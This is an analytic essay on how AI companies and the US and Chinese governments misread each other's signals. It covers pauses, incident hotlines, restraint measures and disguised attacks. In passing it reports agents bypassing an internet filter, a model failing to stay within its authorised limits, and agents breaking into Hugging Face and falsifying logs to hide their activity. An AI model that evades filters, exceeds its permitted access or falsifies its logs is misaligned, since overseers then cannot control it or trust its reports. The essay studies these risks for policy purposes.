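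These pauses were costly, but a careless company would probably also have paused after such an embarrassing accident. Suppose a rival starts out 40% sure that a developer is cautious. If a cautious developer would pause after the accident with probability 0.95 and a careless one with probability 0.8, the pause should raise the rival's estimate only to 44%. Without an accident, those probabilities might have been 0.4 and 0.1, and the same pause would have raised the estimate to 73%. How long a developer continues its pause after public attention fades may be better evidence of caution than its decision to pause.

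OpenAI announced another pause in September, and its scope was easy to misunderstand. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. "With tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference, and the Associated Press reported simply that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The reports also differed on the cause. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India described an agent that bypassed an internet filter on 20 September to reach an outside chatbot. A competitor that read only one of these reports could easily be wrong about how much OpenAI had stopped or why.

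Restraint is also hard to separate from weakness when a company holds back a model because of the model's own faults. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A rival could correctly conclude both that OpenAI had given up revenue for safety and that it was having trouble controlling its newest model. The second conclusion might encourage the rival to speed up, even if it respected OpenAI's decision.

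Clark (2026) says in *Import AI 468* that a slowdown among competing AI companies needs trust and transparency to succeed. He draws on a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how competitors see its pauses. If they mistake a pause for temporary weakness, they have a reason to use the time to get ahead.

Public comments don't reveal which interpretation competitors believe. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, Altman agreed and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety. None of them accused a competitor of weakness or of staging a publicity stunt in these remarks, but an executive who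 privately suspected either would gain little by saying so while his own company was under scrutiny.

Changes to competitors' release schedules would be better evidence. If a company brought a launch forward soon after learning of a rival's pause, and its employees cited the pause as the reason in internal messages, that would suggest the company saw the pause as an opportunity. The earlier date alone would not be enough, because the company might have finished early or been responding to a different competitor.

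## Ways to reduce misreading, and their limits

A company that wonders why a rival has paused training could ask, but it might not believe the answer, and its competition lawyers might object to the contact. Governments have spent more than sixty years building better ways to ask and answer such questions. The main remedies address different errors.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Intended effect |
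|---|---|---|
| Direct channel | Blaming the wrong actor or motive for a sudden event | The sender explains the event before the other side responds |
| Advance notice and rules of conduct | Taking a routine act for a hostile one | The observer expects the act and knows its purpose |
| Shared vocabulary | Disagreeing about what a promise covers | Both sides settle definitions before they need them |
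| Exercises | Not knowing how an act looks from abroad | People playing the other side say what they concluded |
| Coherent strategy | Choosing the worst explanation for contradictory acts | One stated purpose accounts for all of them |
| Restraint measures | Fearing what a rival will do once it has powerful AI | The rival limits its own future choices |

### Direct channels

Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes waited hours for each other's messages during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because officials thought written messages would be easier to translate and harder to misunderstand.

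The hotline worked well on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 people. The US Navy sent aircraft toward the ship, and the Soviet Union, Egypt's main arms supplier, could have mistaken the flight for an attack on Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. Moscow did not respond to the flight, though nobody can show that it would have done so without the message.

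Johnson's message was easy to send, but Moscow had good reason to believe it because Soviet ships were following the American fleet and would soon have exposed a lie about the planes. In December 1979, President Carter used the same hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited his troops, although they had just killed the head of that government. A fast channel helps when both sides want to avoid a clash, but it does little to stop either side from lying or to make a true explanation believable.

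A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Refusing to talk can show displeasure, which makes a channel least reliable when relations are worst.

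In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to build a channel for AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials had just held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Trump and Xi then announced the channel and a continuing dialogue at their Washington summit. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House promised another exchange "by November", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the date as "in November".

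It is unclear whether that exchange took place on time. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but UDN gives 27 November as the confirmed date for the officials' dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as upcoming.

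Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that dedicated technical staff run the channel. That could also make calls less likely to go unanswered, because an engineer who answers does not appear to be making a diplomatic concession. But an engineer can't promise that the government will not attack, so leaders would still need a separate line. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

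### Notice, rules and definitions

The closest Cold War model for reporting AI incidents is an American-Soviet agreement of September 1971. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of some missile launches. Confidence-building measures like these make military activity easier to predict or check.

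Advance notice helps only if it reaches the people monitoring for an attack. In January 1995, Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights, having told Russia weeks earlier. The message never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin later said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Similarly, if an American agency warned Beijing about a runaway AI agent, the warning would have to reach the people defending the network the agent was entering.

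Governments also have to decide which events to report. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, European states, the United States and Canada had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops. That rule would not have covered Able Archer 83, the most notorious exercise of the decade, because it involved hardly any troops. A badly chosen threshold for AI incidents could have the same flaw. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. If an agent quietly entered a missile-warning network and damaged nothing, the incident might fall below that threshold, although it would alarm a government far more.

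Triolo proposes unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as one trigger. This would cover quiet intrusions, but also many trivial ones. He adds that both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, because a government cannot share information about incidents it does not know about.

The evidence for rules of conduct is encouraging but comes mostly from naval encounters. After the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 to stop dangerous manoeuvres such as mock attacks on each other's ships, both reported fewer bad encounters. Relations were improving anyway, so the agreement was not the only cause. The United States and China have a similar arrangement. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* describes a November 2026 meeting at which officers reviewed how well the two sides had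 followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. However, these talks can stop when they would be most useful. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

Rules depend on shared definitions, but the US and Chinese governments do not use the same name for AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept referring to artificial intelligence. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and an official who took the word in that sense might think the channel did not cover today's agents. The difference may be harmless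 if everyone knows it reflects only Trump's preference.

"Incident" is harder to define. The investor Stephen Wu asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether it includes a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to Chinese state television, proposes that the November talks settle what counts as a severe loss of control, how soon each side must report one, and what happens if it doesn't.

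A vague agreement can create new misreadings. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Washington has also not explained whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If China later fielded drones that chose targets within an approved operation, American officials could conclude that China had broken the agreement, while Chinese officials believed they had kept it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

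### What race simulations show

Exercises can help senders learn how their actions look to others. The CSET brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recommends building costly signals into tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments or companies. Each team could write down what it meant by each of its moves and what it thought the other teams meant by theirs. Comparing the notes afterwards would show where the teams misread one another, a comparison governments can rarely make in a real crisis.

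The largest published record of AI race games comes from *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams representing the United States, China and technology companies compete to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

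Players usually formed national blocs, with American companies siding with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. Companies told governments how much they cared about safety but often gave it little priority internally. Spying and deception were common, and teams struggled to trust one another even when they had agreed to slow down. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, although several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time.

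These results suggest that more communication may not help much when players expect to be deceived and often are. They also cast doubt on the idea that misreading causes most of the danger, because a team that distrusted its rivals' promises was often right.

The games are weaker evidence about how real governments would behave. The facilitators reported patterns from memory, and the game exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules direct players toward such risks. Players also face no real consequences for starting a war. American participants may know too little about Chinese politics to play the Chinese government well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even US citizens had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. An exercise with retired Chinese and American officials playing their own countries would better test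 how each side reads the other, if the officials were willing to be frank.

### One strategy, several messages

The CSET brief also advises governments to make their signals part of a coherent strategy and to keep public and private messages consistent. A rival that hears reassurance in a private meeting and threats in a public speech may believe whichever fits its existing fears.

Washington sent a mixed message in November 2026. Days before the Shenzhen summit, it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. At the summit, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Treasury, whose head leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had helped write the chip rule. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably suspect that the talks were cover for the restrictions.

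The two acts are compatible if Washington wants both to stay ahead and to avoid accidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had already described a relationship in which the countries compete but work together to reduce risks. Stating such a purpose gives observers an alternative to assuming bad faith, though a government planning to deceive would give the same explanation.

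Contradictory acts do not always look hostile. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Chinese officials blamed the latest restrictions on divisions within the Trump administration, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the president. If she is right, a coordinated American policy might have alarmed them more.

Consistent messages from a government and its companies have a similar drawback. If OpenAI and Anthropic repeated whatever the White House said about China, foreign officials would have more reason to treat them as parts of the state. Companies can make themselves easier to understand by giving their own reasons for their decisions, even when those reasons embarrass their government.

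The brief also describes a tension between transparency and security. A developer that publishes how it tested a model for hacking ability shows outsiders that it was careful, but may also teach hackers what the model can do. Reporting an incident carries the same risk, because a rival that reads how an agent escaped learns how capable the agent is and where its owner's defences are weak. Triolo expects the durability of the US-China channel to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A short report giving the time, the affected systems and the steps under way to stop the agent would be safer to send, but the other side would wonder what it left out.

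### Demonstrating restraint

The remedies so far mostly help a government explain what it is doing now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals about what it would do with far more power. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. They claim only that this strategy is plausible enough to weigh against the alternatives, not that it is the best one. Its purpose would be to protect the United States from rivals who might otherwise attack first out of fear.

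The power shift problem affects penalties as well as evidence, because a penalty that would hurt today may seem trivial once AI has made the United States much stronger. Suppose Washington promises to forfeit assets worth 5% of its yearly national income if it ever attacks. If AI then makes the economy ten times larger, those assets will be worth only 0.5% of yearly national income. The type shift problem gets worse over time, because each election can bring in people with different aims. Even if a rival is sure that today's government is restrained, if each of the next three presidential elections has a 10% chance of producing an aggressive government, the chance of avoiding one throughout is 73%.

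Ordinary costly signals are poorly suited to both problems. Patell and Guest think American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Other states might be unable to punish a country that no longer needed them. There is some evidence that promises can work under more normal conditions. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, but nobody can run that experiment with a country that is about to become dominant.

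They therefore outline several weaker measures that the United States could combine, plus some speculative ones in case those are not enough.

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Repeated contact shows whether American aims are changing | Officials can lie |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave | American AI systems would tend to refuse to help with conquest | Developers cannot yet make models obey reliably |
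| More congressional control over first strikes and covert action | A president would face more objections and higher political costs | Congress could approve the attack |
| Keeping many American AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked | Washington might take them back by force |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | They would be useless for a first strike | Nobody has shown how to define and detect aggression reliably |

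The chip proposal would impose a reducible cost, since the United States could keep using the chips remotely as long as it kept its word. Patell and Guest also consider a system that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike. An error in the detector would itself be catastrophic, so it is hard to imagine any government accepting such a system.

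The most complete reassurance would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes conquest impossible. If it held, neither a change of government nor a gain in power would matter. But a rival would have to verify that known American systems could not or would not help with conquest, and that no secret systems existed. It would also need to know that the approved systems would not help build less restrained successors or invent new weapons that worked without AI. Patell and Guest acknowledge that these problems are unsolved.

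Restraint is more feasible if the rival doubts that AI will give the United States a decisive advantage. In the earlier example, a rival attacked if it saw more than a 15% chance that AI could give a decisive advantage, that the United States would get one, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival is certain of the first two, reassurance has to lower its estimate of the third below 15%. If it puts the first two at 50% and 80%, an estimate of 37% for the third is low enough, because $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.37 = 14.8\%$. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years also needs the promise of restraint to last only until then.

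Some restraint measures could increase the fear they are meant to reduce. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, but warn that rivals could take the change as a sign that such weapons are coming. Suppose a rival puts the probability of American aggression at 0.5, of a decisive American advantage at 0.4, and of the third factor at 0.5, for an overall chance of 10%. If the new oversight lowers the first estimate to 0.4 but raises the second to 0.6, the overall chance rises to 12%. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, since new oversight is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. That seems reasonable for routine changes, but less so for a dramatic announcement.

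### The problem of excuses

None of these measures helps much when a government has to decide whether to believe a claim that a harmful act was an accident. Rivals can disguise attacks as accidents if it always believes such claims, and real accidents will lead to retaliation if it never does. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026 that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

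Suppose a hostile government gains $G$ from a disguised attack, whatever happens next, and loses $L$ if the victim retaliates. If the victim accepts a share $b$ of such excuses, the attack is worthwhile when

$$G > (1-b)L, \quad \text{or} \quad b > 1 - \frac{G}{L}.$$

If an attacker gains 2 from an attack and loses 10 when the victim retaliates, the victim can accept just under 80% of excuses without inviting disguised attacks. But it will then retaliate against about one in five real accidents. If the gain is 8, it can accept only 20% and will retaliate against four in five. So a fixed rate of forgiveness, which works well in repeated games where each round matters little, is dangerous when a single attack could be very valuable.

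The policy is also hard to maintain. If it deters every disguised attack, the only incidents left are accidents, and a government that knows this has no reason to retaliate. Attackers who expect it not to retaliate will try again.

Better evidence about whether an act was deliberate reduces the problem. Suppose investigators expose 60% of disguised attacks and wrongly blame 5% of real accidents, and the victim retaliates only when they find that the act was deliberate. If retaliation would make an attacker lose 10, the attacker expects to lose 6. That deters an attack worth 2, and only 5% of real accidents lead to retaliation, but it doesn't deter an attack worth 8. Sabotage of a leading AI project could easily be worth that much, so a claim that the damage was accidental would be hardest to believe where a mistaken response might do the most harm.

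Prompt disclosure can help because a confession is more convincing if it comes before the victim has found anything. Israel told the United States within about two hours that it had attacked the *Liberty* by mistake. But early accounts are often wrong, as the US Navy's were after it shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, and a correction can make the first account look like a lie. With AI agents, the developer may not know what happened either. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The sender could sensibly limit its first statement to what it has confirmed and promise to report further.

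Compensation is a costly signal of innocence only if it exceeds what a deliberate attacker would have gained. The United States paid China $32.5 million for the deaths, injuries and damage from the bombing of its Belgrade embassy, far less than the value of crippling a rival's military communications. It paid the families of the Iranian passengers killed on Iran Air Flight 655 nearly eight years after shooting the plane down, too late to affect what Iran's leaders believed during the war with Iraq.

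Payment can still prevent escalation by giving the victim's leaders something to show an angry public. Israel compensated the families of the *Liberty*'s dead within a year. Dean Rusk, then the American secretary of state, never accepted that the attack was an accident, but the US government valued its relationship with Israel and did not pursue the matter. An excuse does not have to convince everyone if the victim would rather not fight. The United States and China, however, have less reason to accept a doubtful excuse from each other.

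Outside investigation has the best chance of changing beliefs, if investigators can get the evidence. After the Soviet Union shot down the South Korean airliner in 1983, it secretly recovered the flight recorders and kept them. Russia released them a decade later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, concluded that the crew had strayed off course without noticing.

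The equivalents of flight recorders in an AI incident would be the agent's logs, its instructions and perhaps the model itself. Even an innocent government might consider these too sensitive to share, so its refusal to allow an investigation would be hard to interpret. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 40% chance that an intrusion was deliberate, and that a guilty government would refuse an investigation 90% of the time and an innocent one 60% of the time. A refusal should raise the victim's estimate only to 50%. If the two governments had agreed beforehand that investigators from a third country would examine the logs without copying the model, an innocent government might refuse only 10% of the time. If a guilty one would still refuse 90% of the time, a refusal should raise the estimate to 86%.
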